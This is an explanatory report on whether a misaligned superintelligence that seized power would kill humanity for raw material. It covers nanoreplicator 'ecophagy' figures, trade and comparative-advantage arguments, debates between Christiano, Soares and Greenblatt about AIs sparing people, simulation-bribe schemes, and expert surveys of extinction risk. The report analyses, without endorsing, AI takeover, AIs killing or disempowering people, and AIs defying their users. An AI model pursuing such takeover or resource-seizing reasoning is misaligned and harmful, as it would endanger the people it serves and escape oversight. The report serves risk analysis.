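The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. To move atoms one by one, a machine would need fingers, which would also be made of atoms. They would be too fat to fit into the space where a chemical reaction takes place, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, only machines that would bring reactive molecules together in the right position. He pointed out that ribosomes already build proteins in living cells under molecular control.

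Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley said that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon, and he asked what kind of chemistry Drexler would use instead. They did not agree. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, so the dispute was about whether engineers could make machines that used other materials and worked much faster.

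In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed that self-replicating nanomachines could consume all life on Earth and asked how quickly they would do it. Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, called this "global ecophagy", or eating of the environment.

Living things would be a better raw material than rock for Freitas's machines. The machines would consist largely of carbon in a diamond-like form, and carbon makes up about 23% of the human body by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living matter would also supply the energy to build them, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. This is probably the best argument that an AI would use human bodies as material, although they contain only about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in living things. Freitas estimates that the sea holds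 about 35 times as much dissolved carbon as all living things do, but dissolved carbon would not supply the energy.

The simplest suitable machine might have 70 million atoms and take 100 seconds to copy itself. With nothing to slow them down, its descendants would consume the biosphere in a little over two hours.

Waste heat would slow them down a great deal. Freitas assumes that it takes about 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of machine, all of which ends up as heat. He considers the last doubling, when machines that already make up half of the biosphere consume the other half. The shortest time this can take without heating the surface above a temperature T is

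t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

where t is in seconds and T is in kelvin. E, the heat released, is about 5 × 10²³ joules on his figures. The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates into space at temperature T, and the second is the power it receives from the Sun. The difference is how much extra heat the Earth can get rid of each second.

In this simple model, the Earth is at 281 kelvin without the machines. The last doubling takes about 20 months if the machines warm it by 4 °C, and about four months if they warm it by 19 °C. They could finish in about two weeks if they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, but going much faster would burn the living matter they were trying to use. Bar-On and colleagues later found only half as much carbon in living things as Freitas assumed, which would roughly halve all of these times.

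The result depends on how efficient the machines are. Drexler calculated that in theory they might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make the process a thousand times faster. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency. A shortage of elements could also slow the machines down. The designs he examined contained 4% to 8% sulphur, compared with about 0.2% in the human body, so they might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves because they would have to collect enough sulphur.

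Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond, because machines that worked quickly would produce enough heat to be detected, and those that stayed cool would need many months. He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so hard to design. His later book with Ralph Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, says that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

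All of this is more reassuring about a laboratory accident than about an AI. A superintelligence could put in the long, deliberate effort that the design requires. If it had already taken over, there might be nobody able to act on the warning. And 20 months is short compared with the decades a Dyson swarm might take.

### The same toolbox as bacteria

Bacteria are tiny machines that have copied themselves for billions of years without reducing the world to dust. According to an objection published in Astral Codex Ten, artificial machines would do no better. To copy themselves in the wild, they would have to use the same common elements as bacteria, mainly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and the same source of energy, chemical reactions. Intelligence would not free them from these limits. People can kill tigers because they have fire, forges and iron, but babies are not born with these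 things.

Freitas's own figures give this some support. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes. He doubted that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than natural enzymes, which evolution has been improving for a very long time. He estimated that living things use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

One reply is that evolution has not found every good design. Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real ones. This is plausible because real plants capture so little of the light they receive. Freitas also notes that each kind of fast-growing bacterium can digest only certain materials, and only at a suitable temperature and acidity. A designed machine might handle more materials and conditions, but it would then be more complicated and probably slower to copy.

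A better reply is that an AI could build mines, power stations and factories that together make all of each other's parts, so each machine would not need its own forge. Such an industry would copy itself as surely as a swarm of nanobots, without depending on Drexler's chemistry. The objection from bacteria is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could destroy the biosphere within days by mixing a few chemicals, but it has little force against an AI that first builds a large industry.

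People sometimes support faster forecasts by pointing out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, accepts that this proves some physical things can double very quickly, but calls it weak evidence about what AI could build. The paper complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build nanotechnology or a Dyson swarm. It suggests that researchers choose one technology, specify the AI's abilities and the number of copies, and estimate how long they would take to build it. Researchers could start by assuming a billion AIs as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones surely could too.

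Epoch AI could think of only one public study of this kind, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build. He found that the system could double in weeks.

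## Why might a misaligned AI leave people alive?

An AI that could run an industry without human workers would no longer need people, but it might still have a reason to let them live. It might profit from trading with them, it might care about them slightly, or somebody else might reward it for sparing them. Trade and rewards would count against premise 4 of the raw-material forecast, because the AI would then lose something by killing people. Concern for people would count against premise 2, that the AI's goals give human survival no weight.

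### Hot dogs and buns

People who hope that a superintelligence would trade with humanity can cite a respected economic principle, David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
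|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours making 30 hot dogs and 8 hours making 30 buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania has saved five.

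This works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gets hot dogs and Sylvania gets buns in less time than it would take to make them at home.

Trade can benefit both people and an AI even when the AI is far more efficient at producing everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10.

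But the AI could also take the person's 10,000 joules and make 500 cat videos. It would gain a thousand times as much energy by robbing the person as by trading. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. Trade would give an AI a reason to leave Earth its light only if people could use that light to make more of what the AI wants than the AI could. He thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

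Trade therefore protects people from a selfish AI only if

T > U − C

where T is what the AI gains by trading with them, U is what it could make from the land, food and energy they use, and C is what it would cost to take these things. In Yudkowsky's example, T is one hour for Freedonia. If Freedonia also had to feed the Sylvanians, and growing their food took three hours, it would lose two hours by keeping them alive. Or suppose the Sylvanians fed themselves, but Freedonia could save five hours by farming their land and would need two hours to conquer it. Conquest would then gain it three hours, compared with one from trade.

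Trade would protect people best early on, when the AI had few robots and people could still defend what they owned. As its machines improved, the AI would have less use for human labour, and it could take human land more easily and do more with each joule it took.

### The fate of horses

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects a capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something when cars arrived, but he notes that their numbers fell dramatically, and that the ones still around are there because some people enjoy having them. He thinks cows have done better partly because nobody can yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful, which cultured meat may change. People's atoms matter little, since the AI could easily get others. The energy people use matters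 more, because the 100 watts that keep a body going could run a machine that did the same work better.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that Ricardo's law never applied to horses. It applies only to partners who can refuse to trade and live on what they have. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on what he wanted.

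A horse had no pasture of its own to live on if it refused its owner's terms. If it had owned one, and people had respected that, it could have ignored cars. Likewise, people with enough land to feed themselves could live without selling their labour to an AI as long as the AI respected their ownership, but comparative advantage gives it no reason to respect it.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, is more hopeful about trade. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he responds to readers who had cited the example of horses against his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise, trade and become more productive. He accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat, and says his case rests on history and plausibility rather than mathematical deduction. *On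 comparative advantage and AGI* objects on the same point, arguing that no law of economics keeps wages above subsistence. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that the theory doesn't predict how the two sides will divide the gains.

Tabarrok also assumes that people will own the AIs and spend the profits on things other people make. That is reasonable if the AIs work under human law. But after a takeover, people would own only what the AI let them keep, so his argument is a much better answer to fears about wages than to fears about extinction.

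A related hope is that AIs will keep something like human law for their own benefit. Chakrabarti (2025) published an open letter to future AIs, revised from a 2023 version by James Miller and others, hoping it will end up in their training data. The letter argues, among other things, that markets are useful even to very powerful agents and depend on property rights. An AI that is unsure of remaining the most powerful might want others to respect its property later. Treating people well now would show possible partners that it can be trusted.

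Shared law could help protect people if several AIs had similar power and each worried about becoming the weakest. But the AIs could also agree to respect only each other's property. European settlers had courts and contracts among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. Yudkowsky points out that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land. Shared law would protect people only if the AIs found it hard to exclude them, for example because weaker AIs feared being excluded next.

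### How little it would take

Christiano's 2023 reply, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, relies on his estimate that sparing people would take at most about a billionth of an AI's resources. It does not depend on people being useful to the AI.

Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to only about $100 a year. He wrote that most human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Because preferences form in messy ways, he saw many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of such concern to 50%, but not to 10%.

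Christiano still thought that a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was war between AIs. Weak AIs might also kill many people during a takeover, for instance by carrying out threats to make others back down. Or an AI might have an awkward preference, such as wanting the Earth in particular for a giant data centre. He thought an AI might also kill people for resources because it did not care about them at all, but he considered this less likely than any of the other causes.

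Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how easily one AI could gain a decisive lead. If Soares is right, the main way Christiano expects people to die disappears, and their survival depends mostly on whether the winning AI cares about them. In Christiano's account, people could die even if every AI cared about them a little, because each would lose too much by slowing down to protect them.

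They also disagreed about whether people would remain a threat. Soares had argued that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to stop them from building a rival. Another commenter answered that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. The AI would be using similar guards everywhere else, so it would only need more copies. This is a good answer for an AI that has already secured the planet, but not for a new one with only a few data centres.

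### Caring in the right way

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slight concern is not enough, because the AI also has to care in the right way. They reject the idea that AIs lie on a single scale from cruel to kind. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. It could have drives resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, which people would call humane, and later preserve an edited version of humanity that it found more agreeable.

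They also imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a taste for novelty. It would create one wonderful day and repeat it forever. They do not expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could probably fix the last mistake. They argue that a few human values without the others can produce a terrible result, and that having only some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight.

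Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. If the AI granted every wish within a small resource budget, humanity would last only until someone wished for its destruction. If it moved people's minds into a computer and left them alone, the first person to master the new environment might rule the others until the stars burned out.

All this is strong evidence that slight concern for people would probably not lead to a good future, but survival requires much less. People who live the same day over and over are still alive. An AI could completely misunderstand freedom, love and fun and still keep people alive, as long as it placed some value on these particular people continuing to exist.

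An AI that liked having people around might not value real people in particular. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes observed that a child who wants a pet may be happy with a plush toy. Similarly, the AI could make imitations of people because they took fewer resources, which would fit Soares's expectation that it would prefer an improved copy of humanity. An AI's concern for people would reliably protect them only if it included some respect for what they want.

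Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote those notes, thinks that kind of respect is fairly natural. He asks whether humans who met aliens that wanted to stay on their planet and not become computers would do something to them as bad as killing them. A critic replied by imagining a planet whose inhabitants dream of turning themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. The example shows that respect for others has limits, but the humans in it are trying to save the children. It gives no reason to think that they would destroy the planet for its resources.

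A reader on Redwood Research's site gave only about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with the right sort of concern for people. The reader argued that a lot would have to go right for that concern to survive superintelligence, and that if so much had gone right, there would probably have been no takeover. A takeover would be evidence that alignment had gone badly, so it should lower the estimate, but 1% seems too low. An AI could want power more than it wanted to obey and still not want anyone dead. People who seize governments do not usually try to kill all their subjects, though they also have the reason that they want someone to rule.

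### One galaxy or a billionth of them

Another objection is that an AI might care slightly about the right thing and still give up nothing for it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole grocery budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. The commenter who gave this example pointed out that a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, so even a billionth of an AI's resources is a huge amount to give up for something it barely wants.

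Suppose, as in the small model from earlier in the report, that the AI can reach four billion galaxies and values each at one point, and that sparing people would delay it by a year, making it lose about one galaxy. If it values human survival at half a point, it would prefer to keep people alive when nothing else is at stake, but it will kill them for the galaxy. If it is instead willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has for human survival, it will accept the delay, because a billionth is four galaxies and the delay loses only about one.

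Greenblatt answered that he meant the second kind of concern. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, and would treat aliens the same way. But he said humans often have other motives. He thinks even mostly utilitarian people, who judge acts mainly by the total good they produce, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. One critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share this tendency, arguing that applying it generally would badly hamper the AI's other abilities.

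An AI could spare people simply because it had a rule against killing them. The critic is right that an AI which treated a billion galaxies much like one would make bad decisions, but an AI with this rule could still weigh galaxies correctly. Most people follow a rule against murder regardless of how much they would gain by breaking it. An AI that did the same would give up only one galaxy in four billion. The arithmetic alone doesn't show whether an AI would have such a rule, and nobody knows whether training would produce one or whether it would last once the AI could change itself.

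### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI with no concern for people might spare them if somebody offered it something in return. In the simplest version of this argument, an AI that spreads through space may eventually meet aliens, some of whom might want humans to exist. The AI could keep people in case they turned out to be valuable. Chakrabarti's letter makes this case and adds that destroying humanity is hard to undo, so an AI that expects to learn much more should keep its options open.

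Soares accepts that an AI might save brain scans and sell them to aliens, but it could kill people after scanning them. A scan is easier to store than a living person and might appeal to more buyers, some of whom might prefer untouched specimens to a population that had changed over millions of years. Greenblatt replies that keeping people physically alive would be only slightly harder for the AI than scanning them, since the main drawback in both cases is the short delay while it gathers them up.

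A less familiar reason is that the AI could be in a simulation designed to reward it for sparing people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity ever builds a safe superintelligence, humanity should use some of its wealth to simulate worlds in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. The AI would get ten real planets if it spared the simulated people and none if it harmed them.

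An AI that has just taken over would then have to consider whether its own world is one of these tests. If sparing people loses it one planet in the real world and gains it ten in a simulation, it does better on average by sparing them when the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven. Matolcsi concedes that the real loss might be the delay rather than the planet, so the reward might have to be several galaxies. He thinks humanity could still provide that.

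Matolcsi considers his plan much the same as acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each help the other because each can predict what the other will do. For example, people in a world where alignment succeeded might make paperclips for an AI in a world where it failed, if that AI spares the people there. Under a related proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an AI might help distant strangers because its own decision is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will do.

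Soares discounts all this. He sees no particular reason why anyone running a simulation would reward an AI for kindness to humans. He also suspects that humanity's success or failure is already close to settled. If success would have needed 75 lucky coin flips in a row, its chance was about one in 40 billion trillion, and the few successful worlds would not have enough resources to trade for even one star in every failed world. The survivors would also have to guess what each AI wanted, and they might prefer to keep their resources for themselves. He says that ECL has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has tried to examine it closely.

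Matolcsi answers most of these points. People running a simulation could watch the AI to find out what it wants. The argument depends on whether some civilisation like ours succeeds, and the chance of that could be much higher than our own chance from our present position. Some people would also be willing to give up resources for this, including Matolcsi, who promises to do so if he can.

That promise is a weak point. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up, which the adult would not be bound to keep. Another pointed out that an AI that won could run simulations too. If AIs win much more often than people do, they would have far more resources for simulating worlds in which sparing people earned nothing, so a young AI would have less reason to expect a reward.

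These incentives are even harder to assess than the AI's own concern for people, because they depend on who else exists, what those others want, what they would offer in return, and whether the AI takes such arguments seriously. They also do little to protect people while the AI is still fighting for control. Matolcsi admits that an AI would probably use nuclear weapons on the United States if doing so brought it closer to world domination, because losing part of a possible reward would matter less to it than winning.

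### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Greenblatt quantified these considerations in Redwood Research's notes, which he described as speculative and "pretty low-effort". All of his figures assume that a misaligned AI has already taken over. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. His definition of death includes some fates that most people would describe differently, such as an AI rewiring people against their will until they are effectively different people.

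He begins with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from its own concern or from outside payment. He then gives an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough. It might not be if the AI is very impatient, if it is racing other AIs, or if it never gets round to acting on so small a priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying the two gives

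0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that people are safe from the expansion.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI's motive to spare people is much stronger than that. A motive that strong would overcome most of the obstacles, so he raises the 80% to about 85%. He also makes a small adjustment because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. This leaves roughly a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

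| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants to change them beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average, counting extinction |

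The figures in the last row assume that the expansion has not already killed everyone. Adding up the middle column gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

His figure of half of humanity is an average over cases that range from almost nobody dying to everybody dying, not a prediction that half will die. His 15% estimate is for industrial expansion, which includes deaths from heat and pollution as well as those in the raw-material forecast.

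The least secure number is the 85%, because much of it comes from outside payment. In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people at only about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that trade would supply the incentive, provided that the AI took such deals seriously and nobody paid more for something else. A reader who shares Soares's doubts about outside payment should therefore replace 85% with 35%. With the rest of the method unchanged, the chance that people are safe from the expansion falls to about

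0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30

and the chance that it kills a large fraction of them rises from about 25% to 70%. Few people who quote Greenblatt's estimate would guess that it depends so heavily on aliens and simulations.

He also raised his own estimates, to about a 35% chance that the expansion would kill more than half of people and about a 25% chance that it would lead to something like extinction. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction after a takeover would be about a third.

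Greenblatt based his view of deaths in the takeover itself partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population. Killing people can provoke a stronger response, which an AI that is already gaining power quietly has reason to avoid. His critics replied that an AI, unlike a coup leader, does not need subjects. One of them suggested that an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war, because the war would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt estimated that such a war would kill fewer than a quarter of people, leaving more than six billion survivors whose fate the AI would still have to decide.

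### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, in a comment on Greenblatt's estimate, expected a much sharper split between nearly everyone surviving and nearly everyone dying. Without assuming a takeover, he gave a 63% chance that superintelligence would kill fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He calculated that if a takeover happens, about 89% of people die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. That figure implies that nearly everyone dies in about 78% of takeovers, because the 29% makes up 78% of the 37% chance that at least 1% of people die.

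Levin's main reason is that he thinks people would fight back rather than let an AI's factories boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks societies hold together until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Once an AI had broken those defences, little would stop the killing.

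He compares the possible outcomes to those of airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about half the passengers survive. Similarly, he thinks very few combinations of ability and intention would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity.

Unlike an aeroplane, however, an AI can choose how many people to kill. An AI that cared slightly about people could fight until it had won and then stop, which is one way to get the intermediate outcomes that Levin considers unlikely. Resistance also matters less in Greenblatt's case, where the AI already holds effectively all power and could move people into shelters before the oceans warmed. Levin's argument is strongest for an AI that starts to expand while people still have armies, since it would have to deal with their resistance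 before it could safely be generous.

He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests as carefully as the others assume. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a deranged or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if killing them would do it great harm and sparing them would take few resources. But people would be more likely to notice that such an erratic AI was dangerous before it had the power to kill everyone.

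## How likely do forecasters think it is?

Greenblatt's estimates assume that a takeover has already happened. Most forecasts of AI risk don't assume this, and they cover the broader outcomes of extinction, disempowerment or mass deaths, often combining two of these. None of the surveys below included a question about whether an AI would use people, or the things they need to live, as raw material. Their extinction figures therefore give only an upper limit on the chance that everyone dies that way.

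### AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran this round in 2024 and released the report in September 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

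The question covers two very different outcomes, so an answer of 30% could come from someone who thinks AI might kill everyone or from someone who thinks it might rule over eight billion living people.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The 1,321 who saw the simplest version of the question gave a median of 5%, so at most half of them said 10% or more. Their mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers. Even without the top and bottom 5%, answers ran from 0 to 70%.

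The median may have risen less than this comparison suggests. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question, including one about the next hundred years. Two versions had a median of 5%, and the third already had a median of 10%.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. If many researchers declined for the same reason, the results would make the field look more pessimistic than it is.

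About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. There is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the median by being more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

The evidence about researchers like Dietterich is weaker. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents had stayed away because of their opinions. This could have a large effect on the results, though AI Impacts thinks it is unlikely and that any effect would be small. Ten per cent of nonrespondents is about 1,600 people, more than half the number who took part. If all 1,600 would have put the chance close to zero, the true median would be at about the 22nd percentile of the current answers. That is an extreme assumption,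 but with a 15% response rate, the survey can't rule it out.

Someone can give extinction a 5% chance without considering it the main problem with AI. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risks as their biggest worry.

### Superforecasters and the 2026 expert panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts debated with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests. The experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'. Seven people put the risk at exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the other answers ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

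AI has since improved much faster than the superforecasters expected, which is a reason to distrust low estimates that depended on slow progress. It matters less for estimates from people who thought that even very capable AI would be safe, or that governments would step in.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer results, from a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The survey included a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

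| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median experts' answers. They cover a disaster that killed a billion people and left seven billion alive, but not an AI taking power without killing anyone, so they are not estimates of either extinction or takeover.

Experts who gave low figures and those who gave high ones agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would happen and lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed 800 million people.

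Superforecasters are sometimes more pessimistic than experts. The institute also asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters may be pessimistic about accidents and attacks but still doubt that any of them would kill a tenth of humanity.

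### How much depends on who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, using nearly the same question as the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. The Harvard survey added the word "unimpeded" to the question and took place more than two years later, but much of the difference is probably because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

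The same is true of professionals. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the study of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That figure doesn't separate the two outcomes. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought disempowerment was a serious possibility.

AI models' estimates vary far less than people's. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' simplest question to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The most expensive models, which are usually the most capable, gave about 13%, compared with 7% for the cheapest.

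The agreement of 241 models is weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same writing. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers or forecasters, so some of the models may be repeating AI Impacts' results. He also asked them to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster from four options, and they chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time. The options did not distinguish between an AI that wanted people's resources and one that saw people as a threat.

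### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected responses from other people in the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, though he found the pace of progress frightening. Geoffrey Hinton told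 the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high".

Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing, that week, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning was not about extinction, although the article is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

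Some commentators called the warnings a marketing trick. Alexander answers that people outside the companies are just as worried, and that most of the 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey were academics with no company affiliation. He adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked losing $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is justified, partly because people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to go and work on alignment. Company staff can, however, see models and results that outsiders can't.

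Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Her account also shows how easily such figures change as people repeat them. She describes Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, but that was Coxon's deadline, and Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036.

### Individual estimates

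People in the field often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 99.9% by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% by Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader catastrophe.

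| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom"; he expects extinction |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% in a decade | AI kills all humans |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction |
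| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", without a precise definition |

Bengio's and Amodei's words come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites them as evidence of the danger of catastrophe from misaligned AI. But a civilisation-scale catastrophe could leave most people alive, and in the words quoted, Amodei does not name misaligned AI as the cause. His 10–25% therefore does not necessarily make him more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose 10% covers only extinction within one decade.

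Alexander's p(doom) is between one in five and one in three. Soares does not usually give a precise number, but he and Yudkowsky expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. This forecast is conditional, so someone who shared their view and thought there was a 50% chance that governments would ban superintelligence in time would have a p(doom) of around 50%.

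An estimate can easily change by a factor of two depending on how "doom" is defined. Christiano once put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at 50%. He has also said that a takeover would be about as likely as not to kill billions of people. If by doom he meant takeover, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of a takeover that kills billions.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate the risk is to break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. A critic who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used five steps.

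| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not prevent catastrophic misalignment | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods also fail | 30% |
| No failed attempt by an AI alarms people into shutting it down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The result is

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

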